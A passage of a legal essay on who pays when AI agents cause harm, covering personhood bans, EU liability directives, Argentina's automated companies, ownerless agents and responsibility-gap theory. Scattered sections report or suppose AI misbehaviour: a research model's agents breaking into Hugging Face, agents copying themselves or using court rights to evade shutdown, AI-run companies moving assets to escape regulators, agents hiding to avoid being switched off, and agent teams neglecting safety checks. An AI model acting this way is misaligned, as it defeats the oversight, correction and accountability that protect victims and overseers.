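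Banning AI personhood does not stop a company from limiting its losses. Suppose the wholesaler runs its agent through a subsidiary that has only €50,000. No machine has become a person, but the supplier may collect no more than it could have collected from an agent with its own small bank account. Ohio's bill addresses this by letting a victim reach the parent company in three situations:

- The parent intentionally gave the subsidiary too little capital, to avoid paying damages.
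- Someone used the corporate structure to misrepresent, hide or deflect liability.
- The parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself.

Each of these probably requires the supplier to find out why the parent arranged its business as it did. A parent that could show an ordinary commercial reason for the subsidiary might well be safe. The bill also forbids using corporate protections to "evade responsibility" for direct harm from AI, especially where someone was reckless, negligent or deceptive. That might help a victim of a careless parent, but it is less likely to help the supplier, because the wholesaler was careful.

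### Would the bans cover partial legal capacity?

Whether Ohio's bill rules out partial legal capacity for AI depends partly on what counts as personhood. Schirmer presents partial legal capacity as an alternative to personhood, while Mocanu thinks an entity with partial capacity may already be a person with fewer rights. A judge who agreed with Mocanu would have to treat partial capacity as a "form of legal personhood", which the bill forbids.

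The rest of Ohio's bill leaves some room for Beckers and Teubner's proposal, in which the agent owns nothing, holds no office and pays no damages. The agent breaches a duty and the principal is liable for the breach, so a lawyer could argue that the agent never bears liability "in its own right".

Missouri's bill is a bigger obstacle to Beckers and Teubner's liability rule. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would prevent an AI system from being found at fault or liable, and would prevent anyone from escaping liability by putting all the blame on the system. Beckers and Teubner's rule requires the agent itself to act wrongfully. If an agent cannot legally be at fault, it probably cannot commit the wrong that would make its principal liable. The bill could therefore block a rule designed to make companies liable, even though its sponsors wanted to stop companies from escaping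 liability.

A legislature could still make businesses liable for AI agents as they are for employees, because this gives the agent no legal status. It could also still adopt strict liability. California's AB 316 is compatible with partial legal capacity as well, because it only restricts what defendants may argue. The supplier could plead that the agent had committed a wrong, if California law ever recognised that an AI agent can commit one.

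These laws mostly bind judges, since a later legislature can amend or repeal them. Beckers and Teubner thought that courts could grant algorithms partial capacity without waiting for a statute. Where a ban covers partial capacity, courts cannot do this, and supporters have to persuade legislators instead. That may not be a great loss, because someone has to decide which systems qualify and what they can do, and a legislature can settle that before the harm occurs.

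### Reasons for and against the bans

The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said he wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Utah's sponsor reportedly worried that people could "weaponize" personhood. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made humans in his own image.

The worry about shifting blame is reasonable, as Air Canada's attempt shows. It is a good reason to reject a legal status that lets a company make its agent the defendant in its place, but not to reject one under which the company always pays. Legislators can also address the worry directly, as California did, without taking a position on what AI systems are.

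Rost mainly criticizes these laws for settling the question too early. None of them expires or provides for scientific review, and none distinguishes present AI systems from future ones. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers put the chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade at a median of 25 to 30%. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, and that legislators have good reason to stop companies from blaming their software. He would have the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renewed them, or require a review if a body such as the US National Academies reported that the science had changed. His model is the United Kingdom's standing committee on animal sentience.

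An ordinary statute can be repealed, so he overstates the problem when he writes that the laws settle the question permanently. But legislators rarely revisit a law that causes them no trouble, so an expiry date would still be useful. For liability, a bigger weakness of the bans is that they tie it to consciousness, even though corporations can commit wrongs without being conscious. If researchers found that AI agents had feelings, the supplier would still need someone who could pay the €400,000.

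### Electronic persons in Europe

The European Union considered AI personhood earlier than most governments and then abandoned it. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to study several ways of paying for harm, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Parliament added that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

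The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, warned in 2017 that legal personality for robots would weaken the incentive to take care. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter against the idea. They argued that it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, and that a company is a poor model because humans always direct a company.

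In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they caused to existing people and companies. It also recommended a rule close to the imaginary employee, under which a business that used an autonomous system in place of a human helper would be liable as it would have been for the helper. Courts would judge the system by the standard for humans until such systems outperformed humans, and then against other available systems.

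Under this last refinement, the supplier could lose its claim. It wins under the human standard, but if the wholesaler's agent already outperforms clerks, the court would compare the agent with rival products instead, and the agent may well meet that standard. This would make claims hardest to win for those harmed by the best agents.

In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position in another resolution, which stated that AI systems did not need legal personality and proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems. The Commission did not take up that proposal either, and worked instead on product liability and the rules of proof.

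### The two European directives

The new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer cannot assume that its responsibility ends at the sale. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules.

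Victims must still prove a defect, but they get more help. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect that the victim has shown to be likely. These rules could help the injured infant's family in the Law Commission's household robot example, if they lived in the EU.

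The supplier cannot recover anything under the directive. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Only human beings can claim, and purely financial loss does not count. A company that loses €400,000 of orders because of a false message is excluded on both grounds, even if it can prove that the agent was defective.

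The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that this caused the AI system's harmful output. The company could then have tried to disprove that link.

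The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The formal withdrawal followed in October 2025. Accounts that give different dates usually describe different steps. The withdrawal hurts victims who can prove carelessness but cannot show how it caused their harm because the system is opaque. It does not disadvantage the supplier, because the presumption would have applied only once someone was at fault. Unless national law provides otherwise, a European who suffers a purely financial loss caused by a careful company is in about the same legal position as before 2017.

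### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has gone in the opposite direction. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to reform company law. The bill would let a company operate through AI agents with no employees, as long as its name included the word "Automated", according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that President Javier Milei described these companies as "non-human corporations", in which humans may hold shares but do not have to.

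Under the bill, the company would be the legal person and the AI system would run it. Daniel Vítolo, former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the press had exaggerated the bill's importance and that AI is not yet a legal subject in Argentina. He favors giving AI legal personality so that it can be regulated.

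Milei defended the plan in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He argued that the riskier AI-run businesses are, the more important it is to know which assets a victim can claim. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than have no protection. He also thought AI-run firms might be more cautious than human executives, because bankruptcy would be a kind of death for them.

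His first argument works if the victim would otherwise have nobody to claim against. But where an agent has an owner, the victim could otherwise claim against the owner, and may get less from the new company. PYMNTS reports that Milei considers limited liability a precondition for such businesses to exist, but his statement sets no minimum for the money they would have to hold, so a company could have a net worth of only €1,000. The argument about caution, like Arbel and colleagues' similar one, depends on the AI system caring whether its company survives.

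Milei also promised that automated companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. A fine could work in the same way if the automated company has money, but penalties on human managers could not. Critics quoted by The Next Web (2026) doubt that the threat of prosecution would do much to deter an algorithm. They also think that unlimited liability for the promoter, the person who sets the company up, may offer little protection once the company makes decisions that nobody fully understands.

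The bill met resistance in the Senate, and in August the government decided to amend it, mainly the part on automated companies, as El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports. It was still a bill on 27 September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). If the final text doesn't require a human shareholder or some other person who can be made to pay, a victim could claim only what the company had left.

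## AI agents with no identifiable principal

A company run by AI would appear in a public register, so its victims would know whom to sue. But an AI agent can operate without a company. Suppose someone sets up an agent to buy and sell olive oil for other traders on commission. The agent rents its own servers, pays for them in cryptocurrency and earns €3,000 a month after these costs. It then makes the same mistake as the wholesaler's agent, and a supplier loses €400,000 of orders. The agent's digital wallet holds €30,000, and nobody can find out who set the agent up.

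Neither attribution to humans nor partial legal capacity helps this supplier, because both need a principal who can be made to pay.

### Hidden, out of reach or absent

If the person behind the agent is hiding, the supplier mainly needs information, and courts already have ways to get it. English judges can order a business that has become mixed up in someone's wrongdoing to name its customer, and they allow claims against "persons unknown". In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid hackers a ransom in bitcoin, and investigators traced part of it to an exchange. The High Court froze that part even though nobody knew who the hackers were.

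Even if the supplier knows the owner's name, the owner may live in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment. The supplier then needs assets that a court closer to home can seize.

The owner may also no longer exist. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. In law, such an agent probably still has an owner, because a dead person's property normally passes to their heirs or, in England, to the Crown if there are none. But the heirs may never learn that the agent exists, and inheriting a program does not by itself make them liable for what it does. An agent that has copied itself to a server nobody else controls more clearly has no principal.

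Nobody seems to have found an AI agent with no identifiable principal yet. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) describes a hypothetical one with its own money and server, and writes that existing technology would allow it but no such system has been documented. Lopez runs the AI Rights Institute and has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, which makes this admission more credible. Agents whose owners are hiding may be much more common, but there seems to be no reliable count of them.

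The best-known recent incident had an identifiable principal. In 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to one of the company's research models. As Lopez points out, California therefore knew whom to sue. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling such agents "rogue" or "autonomous" because these words draw attention away from the company's decisions. A law that allowed agents to be sued when they appear to have no owner could also obscure accountability, because it would give owners a reason to hide their ownership.

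### Suing a ship

Like the Law Commission, Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle whose parts can be assigned separately. Their bundle consists of obligations owed by the person and to it. For example, a family might want the law to protect an AI system that has preserved a dead grandmother's stories and advice. An ownerless trading agent needs no such protection, but its victims need a way to hold it to account. Leibo and colleagues would give it duties and make it punishable, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

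Leibo and colleagues use the ship as a model for AI agents with no identifiable principal. They explain that lawyers came to treat the ship itself as the defendant because its owners were often far away or hidden behind several companies. Someone with a claim against a ship can ask a court to arrest it in port. If the owners don't come forward and pay, the court can sell the ship and pay the claim from the proceeds.

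The history only partly supports them. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law had forced its owners to take on. English judges have been less willing to treat the ship as the wrongdoer. In 1997 the House of Lords held that a claim against a ship is really a claim against its owners. On the English view, arresting the ship is mostly a way to make the owners appear in court and provide security.

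On either view, arrest works because a ship is valuable and can only be in one place. A court could order a hosting company to switch off the olive oil agent, but a copy might already be running in another country. The software may also have no resale value. The supplier can only get the €30,000 if a court can gain control of the money in the wallet.

A thing also does not have to be a legal person for someone to bring a claim against it. American prosecutors often sue property directly, as in *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins* (2008), without treating the property as a legal actor. A legislature could let the supplier claim against the wallet in the same way. It would have to specify when the agent's conduct justifies a claim, and it could use the test of whether the message would have been wrongful if a human clerk had sent it.

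### Registration and deposits

Leibo and colleagues recognise that copying is a problem. People can't easily change their bodies or relationships, so it is hard for them to escape punishment by becoming someone else, but an agent can copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as some business owners close an indebted company and reopen under another name. Leibo and colleagues would use registration to make this harder.

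They describe two kinds of register. In one, a registrar examines the agent's code, checks the identity of any operator, and may require a deposit. In the other, an agent can register only if it has a place in a network of relationships. For instance, another party must agree to supervise it and is also punished if supervision fails. The registrar could be a public authority, but agents could instead have cryptographic identities that do not depend on a single authority.

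A court could then take the agent's deposit and its registered title, which is its right to do business. Unregistered agents would be like medieval outlaws, who lost the protection of the law. Other agents would refuse to deal with them to avoid being punished themselves, and the companies that provide language models would refuse to serve them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could also let anyone seize an outlawed agent's assets. That would be risky, because it would reward people for getting a profitable agent deregistered.

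Losing its title would have little effect on the olive oil agent if a copy could register again for free. If registration required a €50,000 deposit, each new start would cost that much. The supplier could also collect up to €80,000 from the deposit and the wallet, a fifth of its loss. A €400,000 deposit would cover the whole loss, but the agent earns only €36,000 a year and would need more than eleven years to save that much.

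Insurance is therefore more practical than a large deposit. But an insurer would want to know who built the agent, how well it works and who can switch it off. If nobody could answer, the insurer would probably refuse cover or charge more than the agent earns. If an insurer did cover it, the supplier could claim from a solvent company.

### Dogs and wolves

Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues also propose registration and insurance, using as their model England's Charter of the Forest of 1217, which, with related laws, had different remedies for different canines. Their paper, which Legal Theory Blog summarises in *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to an owner. A Pomeranian represents an agent that is fairly safe and belongs to someone, while a wolf represents one that is dangerous and belongs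 to nobody.

An agent with an owner would wear a "digital collar", identification that describes what the agent can do and names the responsible principal. An agent without an owner could incorporate to acquire a legal identity. It would need assets or insurance from which a court could order payment before it could use the open network. Because unregistered agents would have restricted access, Boddy and colleagues expect some "wild" agents to register voluntarily, which they call self-domestication.

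Medieval law is a better precedent for the collar than for incorporation. The Charter of the Forest required people in certain areas to have their dogs' front claws cut so that the dogs could not chase the king's deer, and owners who did not comply had to pay three shillings. The rule was enforced through the dogs' owners. Wolves had no owners, and in 1281 Edward I commissioned Peter Corbet to kill all the wolves he could find in five western counties.

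Self-domestication also works only if network operators can recognise unregistered agents and keep them out. If they can, they could just as easily keep out every agent that has no human owner. So incorporation is needed only if society wants some ownerless agents to keep operating.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that traders trust to settle their disputes and that still settles them well once its owner is gone. Switching it off would hurt the people who rely on it. But a court could appoint someone to run it, as courts do for businesses whose owners cannot run them, and the system would then have a responsible human again.

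The other reason is that legal status would change an agent's incentives. An agent that faces certain shutdown if discovered has nothing to lose by hiding. If it can register and keep its money, it has a reason to come forward, and a court then has something to take away. Leibo and colleagues cite a version of this argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also helped devise the A-corp. This argument is the strongest case for giving ownerless agents legal status, but, as with A-corps, it works only for agents with long-term goals, and the olive oil agent may have none.

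### Personhood as a precaution

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that legislators should not wait until they know whether AI systems have interests of their own. Recognising a system that turns out to have none wastes money and complicates the law, but refusing to recognise one that does have interests may cause serious, irreversible harm. Brensing adds that very capable systems with no place in the legal order might act against human interests.

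The proposal uses two companies. An AI system would run the operating company day to day, making contracts and holding assets. A holding company, controlled by a human, would own the operating company and could overrule the AI system or shut it down. Both companies would register in the ordinary way in a country such as Cyprus or Malta. A court could take the operating company's assets, and Brensing says the holding company would bear ultimate liability. A crime or a serious security breach would automatically suspend the AI system's authority.

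In May 2026 Brensing was developing a pilot in Cyprus. Half of the operating company's net profits would fund research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. The pilot is therefore partly a campaign, but it could still show whether registrars, banks and customers will deal with such a company.

Brensing contrasts the plan with Kolt's proposal to keep a responsible human identifiable whenever an agent acts, and says that personhood is for cases where no human was meaningfully involved. But someone has to set up both companies and control the one at the top. Nobody would do this for the olive oil agent, and since the scheme is voluntary, the agent would lose nothing by staying outside it. The plan might prevent some agents from becoming ownerless, but it offers no remedy against an agent that already has no owner.

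Even for agents with an owner, the plan is unclear about who pays. Brensing relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil so that humans cannot hide behind the companies. But a victim would need that remedy only if the holding company were not already liable, or had too little money to pay, as any thinly funded company might.

The precautionary argument can also support refusing personhood, if granting it might be dangerous. Brensing accepts that personhood is not easy to withdraw, because other people's contracts and property come to depend on it.

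### A human in control

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against granting rights to AI systems, because almost any right would make further rights harder to resist, until humans had lost control. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, writes that rights exist to free someone from control. He particularly objects to companies run entirely by AI, which Delaware is considering allowing, because companies already have many of the rights that people have, such as the right to spend money to influence elections in the United States.

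*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group challenges the regulators in court, moves its assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them.

This is a good objection to letting ownerless agents incorporate. If the olive oil agent could form ten companies, it could keep its €30,000 in one that the supplier had not yet sued. Requiring every company to carry insurance would reduce the problem, but only if the insurance covered the supplier's whole loss.

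Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. (Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, notes that even Argentina's bill originally called for a human legal representative.) A national register would give each agent an ID, like a car's licence plate, linking it to a human supervisor. A court could question this person and order them to stop the agent. Agents would also have to record their reasoning in human-readable form, and developers whose agents did not would bear more of the liability. Stricter international rules against money laundering could cut AI-run companies off from banks.

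Leibo and colleagues reply to such proposals that a rule requiring an owner or guardian fails when there isn't one. A statute requiring the olive oil agent to have a supervisor would not give it one. The rule would still be useful because a hosting company would know that an agent with no supervisor was unlawful and should be switched off, although switching it off would not pay the supplier.

Hoel and Aguirre also admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. If the olive oil agent paid a student €200 a month to be its registered supervisor, the supplier could sue the student but would not recover €400,000. Leibo and colleagues similarly worry that poor people might sell their identity credentials to AI agents. A legislator could require the supervisor to carry insurance, which would again give an insurer a reason to find out who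 was really in charge.

The fear of losing control may be overstated, at least as a matter of law. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider an AI system with the strongest possible status, that of a natural person with a right to go on existing. They argue that American law would still let the authorities suspend such a system if it were dangerous, as long as they stored it and could restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If so, a court could certainly order a hosting company to suspend an agent that had only the duties Leibo and colleagues have in mind. The stored copy might also help the supplier prove what went wrong. Hoel and Aguirre's practical worry remains, though, because a right to be heard in court can be used to delay a shutdown while copies start up elsewhere.

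### Hosts, model providers and payment services

Registration affects an agent only if businesses refuse to serve unregistered agents. An agent needs computers to run on, a model to run and some way to receive and spend money. Legislators could therefore put duties on the companies that supply these things, whether or not the law treats the agent as a person.

Hosting companies are probably the best placed to control an agent with no identifiable principal, because no agent can run without hardware. The law could require them to check who their customers are, suspend an agent when a court orders it, and preserve its records. Banks already have to check their customers' identities, and the same duty could cover any service that converts the agent's cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Such a service could freeze funds that passed through it, but not a wallet to which only the agent had the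 key.

Leibo and colleagues propose that model providers check each agent's credentials and consult a list of agents that have been punished. They think this is feasible because only a few identifiable companies can afford to train large models. But some developers let anyone download their models. An agent that runs a downloaded model on rented servers doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer may never know.

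Better identification would help with agents that have an owner who is hiding. Lopez mentions the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project in November 2026 to help people trace an agent to whoever started it. The name and address on a hosting contract may be enough for the supplier to bring an ordinary claim against a human.

These duties would mostly stop further harm. To compensate victims for past harm, a legislature could make a hosting company liable for an agent's wrongs if the company had rented out its servers without checking the customer's identity. The supplier would then have a solvent defendant, and hosting companies could avoid liability by checking. If a criminal had used false papers to get past a host's proper checks, the supplier would still have nobody to sue.

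Britain's compensation scheme for hit-and-run accidents offers a model for that situation. Victims can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund jointly. A similar fund, financed by hosting companies and the businesses that use agents, could compensate people harmed by agents that nobody can trace. It would have to cover purely financial losses, or the supplier would get nothing.

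Requiring intermediaries to check identities inconveniences many honest customers and endangers some, such as dissidents who rent servers anonymously. An agent could also move to a country without that requirement. But registration has the same weaknesses, because it depends on the same companies to turn away unregistered agents.

For now, imposing the duties seems better than creating a new kind of legal person. The duties would work against agents with hidden owners, which probably exist, and agents with no owner, which nobody has yet documented. Personhood would add a lawful way for ownerless agents to keep operating, which will be useful only if such agents appear and people come to depend on them.

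## Whether legal attribution closes the responsibility gap

Suppose a legislature makes the wholesaler liable whenever its agent sends a message that a careful clerk would have checked first. The supplier then collects its €400,000. Matthias could welcome this and still say that nobody was responsible for the message, because nobody had enough knowledge or control. Teubner could reply that the statute had made the wholesaler responsible, and that no gap remained.

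### Where the two arguments part

Gap theorists start with people and ask whether any of them knew and controlled enough to deserve blame. A new statute cannot change what the wholesaler's staff knew when the agent sent its message. Systems theorists start with the law, and their argument has four steps:

1. Something is an actor in a social system if people in that system attribute actions to it.
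2. To be legally responsible for an action is to bear the consequences that the law attaches to it.
3. Legislators and judges can change the rules that decide whose action something was and who bears the consequences.
4. So if an AI agent causes harm and nobody is legally responsible, the law lacks a rule, and lawyers can supply one.

The two sides disagree about whether anyone can be responsible before other people hold them responsible. Gap theorists think someone can, so they think an attribution can be mistaken. If a jury convicts an innocent woman, she is still innocent. Systems theorists can agree that the jury made a mistake, but only if it misapplied the law's own tests, because they think only the law determines who is legally responsible.

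For example, if the court at Autun had convicted the rats, Matthias could have objected that rats cannot deserve blame. A systems theorist would instead say that rats could be wrongdoers under the law of Autun in 1522 but cannot be under French law today.

Gap theorists have no reason to object to a rule that only makes the wholesaler pay. The disagreement matters for punishments that are fair only if whoever receives them deserves them. No statute could make it fair to imprison a purchasing manager who had done her job well. Legal attribution can therefore close a gap in liability but not one in culpability.

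New legal duties can make future culpability gaps smaller. Suppose a statute requires businesses to check a sample of their agents' messages every week. A manager who knowingly ignores this duty has the knowledge and control that blame requires, whereas before the statute it might have been unclear whether she had done anything wrong. The statute doesn't close the gap when people carry out all their duties and still cause harm.

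### Three legal strategies

Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, use the phrase "accountability gap" partly for a more practical problem. Software agents, online pseudonyms and game avatars operate at a growing distance from the people behind them. A victim may be unable to find the person behind an agent, or may find that suing them would cost more than the damage. The authors set out three strategies:

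- In the short term, judges can stretch existing law. For example, they can treat an owner's general intention to use an agent as an intention to make each contract it concludes.
- In the middle term, legislators can give agents limited personhood with strict liability. An agent might keep a small commission from each deal and use it, together with insurance, to pay damages.
- In the long term, legislators can consider full personhood, including human-like rights, if machines become self-conscious.

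Koops and colleagues think blame requires self-consciousness, because a person who is blamed must be able to reflect on an action as their own when others call them to account. They would therefore allow a machine to be liable for damages while a human or a company bore any criminal liability for the same harm. This division is sensible because it lets legislators attribute liability for damages freely but ties punishment to the capacities that gap theorists care about.

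The timetable, in which agents need personhood as they become more independent, is less convincing because independence has little to do with how hard it is to find their owners. A human fraudster using a false name on eBay is just as hard to find. Koops and colleagues also acknowledge that making the agent liable could create a problem if the principal were no longer liable. In 2010 they thought existing law worked well enough for the time being, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about much more capable systems.

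### Matthias's case for machine persons

In his 2007 dissertation, which Koops and colleagues summarise, Matthias argued that future machines could themselves be responsible for the harm they cause. He set five conditions for legal responsibility:

1. The entity acts intentionally.
2. It recognises and responds to reasons.
3. It has second-order desires, meaning desires about its own desires, as when a smoker wishes she did not want to smoke.
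4. It is legally sane.
5. It can tell what it intends from what it merely foresees.

Matthias interprets these conditions functionally. He asks whether holding the machine responsible would achieve what legislators wanted from holding people responsible, not whether the machine has a human mind. A machine could learn from court decisions, earn money, buy insurance and pay damages.

This brings Matthias closer to Teubner, but they still disagree. Matthias thinks a machine must have certain abilities before it can be responsible, so a court could be wrong about whether it has them. Teubner's criterion is whether someone has delegated a decision under uncertainty to the software, and meeting that criterion implies much less about the software's abilities.

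Matthias's argument is weakest on punishment. He suggests that punishing a machine could achieve retribution if it gave the victim satisfaction. Koops and colleagues object that this would be hard to put into practice, and that theories of retribution in criminal law are not about how a particular victim feels. A simpler objection is that if satisfaction were enough, punishing an innocent person whom the victim wrongly believed guilty would also count as retribution.

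### From group agents to AI

The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List reach a similar position by considering corporations. They argue that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose the wholesaler's three directors agree to drop a supplier only if both its prices are too high and its deliveries are late.

| Director | Are prices too high? | Are deliveries late? | Drop the supplier? |
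|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the board accepts each reason for dropping the supplier, but a majority also votes against dropping it. To be consistent, the board must either adopt a conclusion that two directors reject or give up a reason that two directors accept. Pettit and List infer that a group which keeps its views consistent over time is an agent in its own right, even though it consists entirely of people.

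In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has enough control to act on its judgment. He thinks companies can meet these conditions. He uses the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Belgium in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but a manslaughter prosecution failed. Pettit argues that if courts look only at individuals, some of the responsibility for a disaster like this may be assigned to no one.

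List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be responsible moral agents. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had built them to work as moral agents or if some arrangement made somebody else liable for the systems' actions. Beckers and Teubner's principal-agent liability would be one such arrangement.

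A company gets its agency from its people, so comparing AI systems to companies does not show that an agent can be responsible without any humans in it. List accepts that an AI system would itself have to meet the conditions for responsibility. His argument therefore does not support blaming a system merely because a statute calls it an actor.

Pettit also argues that holding a loosely organised group responsible can lead its members to organise themselves so that the group can answer for what it does. Similarly, parents sometimes treat a teenager as responsible before she fully is, because this helps her become responsible. If this worked for AI agents, attribution would help to create the abilities that gap theorists require.

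### Naming a responsible agent

An experiment with teams of AI agents tests a small part of this idea. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent did the work in some runs, and a team of one manager and eight coders did it in others.

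The agents could not both catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, as their goals required. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of about $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the software caught.

A single agent scored about 24 percentage points higher than a team, averaged over five models. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix a problem they found, because it was outside their own task. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, the team's score rose by about 26 points, and by 32 if the manager also wrote a document of the safety requirements. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably help.

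This last result supports Kiener's worry about having too many responsible people. But the safety lead could also change any file, so the experiment does not separate the effect of being responsible from the effect of having the power to act. Naming a lead worked less consistently when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test other companies' models.

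The lead agent faced no penalty and had no legal status. It behaved differently because its instructions were different, which is much less than Pettit's teenager achieves when she learns to answer for herself. A legislator could use the result without making any agent a legal actor, by requiring companies that run teams of agents to give one agent responsibility for safety and the power to act on it. The company would still be liable if that agent failed.

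### The scapegoat objection

If a legislature can assign responsibility to anything by decree, it can assign it to the wrong thing. Chesterman worries about developers who program autonomy into their systems and then disclaim control over them. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that users may similarly excuse a harmful result by saying that "the system decided". An AI agent would be a convenient scapegoat because it does not resent being blamed and its owner may lose nothing as a result.

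Under Teubner's proposal for partial legal capacity, the wholesaler has to pay *because* its agent did wrong, so it gains nothing by blaming the agent. A systems theorist can also reply that insisting on a human culprit produces scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. At the wholesaler, this might be the clerk who switched the agent on.

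This is a good answer about damages but a less complete one about blame. If a court announced that "the agent breached its duty", customers, journalists and voters might blame the company less, though psychologists would have to test whether they do.

### The wish to punish machines

Many people want to punish AI systems. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 3,315 US residents, with similar results in a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human caused in medicine or war.

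On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for humans. The type of culprit (human, robot or program) had a fairly large effect on punishment, explaining about 16% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.16). Whether a human was supervising explained only about 1%.

But participants doubted that punishing a machine would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating was −0.75 for whether it would deter the machine and −0.89 for whether it would achieve retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay damages. They did think machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55).

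Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish machines because they hope to reform them. Their data offer little support for this, because participants who believed more strongly in reform were no keener on punishment (a correlation of −0.02). Those who believed more strongly in deterrence were keener (0.34), so part of the apparent contradiction may come from averaging the answers of people who disagree. Still, most participants wanted some punishment even though they doubted that it would work.

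These findings support Danaher's claim that people look for someone to punish even when no suitable culprit exists. But they are a poor reason to give AI agents legal personality, since the same people did not want machines to have the money that would make them worth suing. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) points out that punishing a company instead may not fully satisfy the public either.

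### Do humans get less blame?

According to the scapegoat objection, people who see an AI system as an agent will blame humans less. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this in three studies. In the third, 101 people read about an AI system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Half were told that the system was called Tony, liked playing the guitar and could make intentional decisions.

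Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI system and several humans and organisations. Tony received 10.2% and the nameless system 5.8%. The company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%, a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.34). The fall was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. A two-tailed test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

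The format of the question also matters, because when shares must add up to 100%, giving more to the AI system means giving less to somebody else. In a study of 163 people who could blame each party as much as they liked, Joo again found that human-like details increased blame for the AI system, but blame for the company did not fall. Its rise from 5.6 to 6.0 out of 7 could have been chance.

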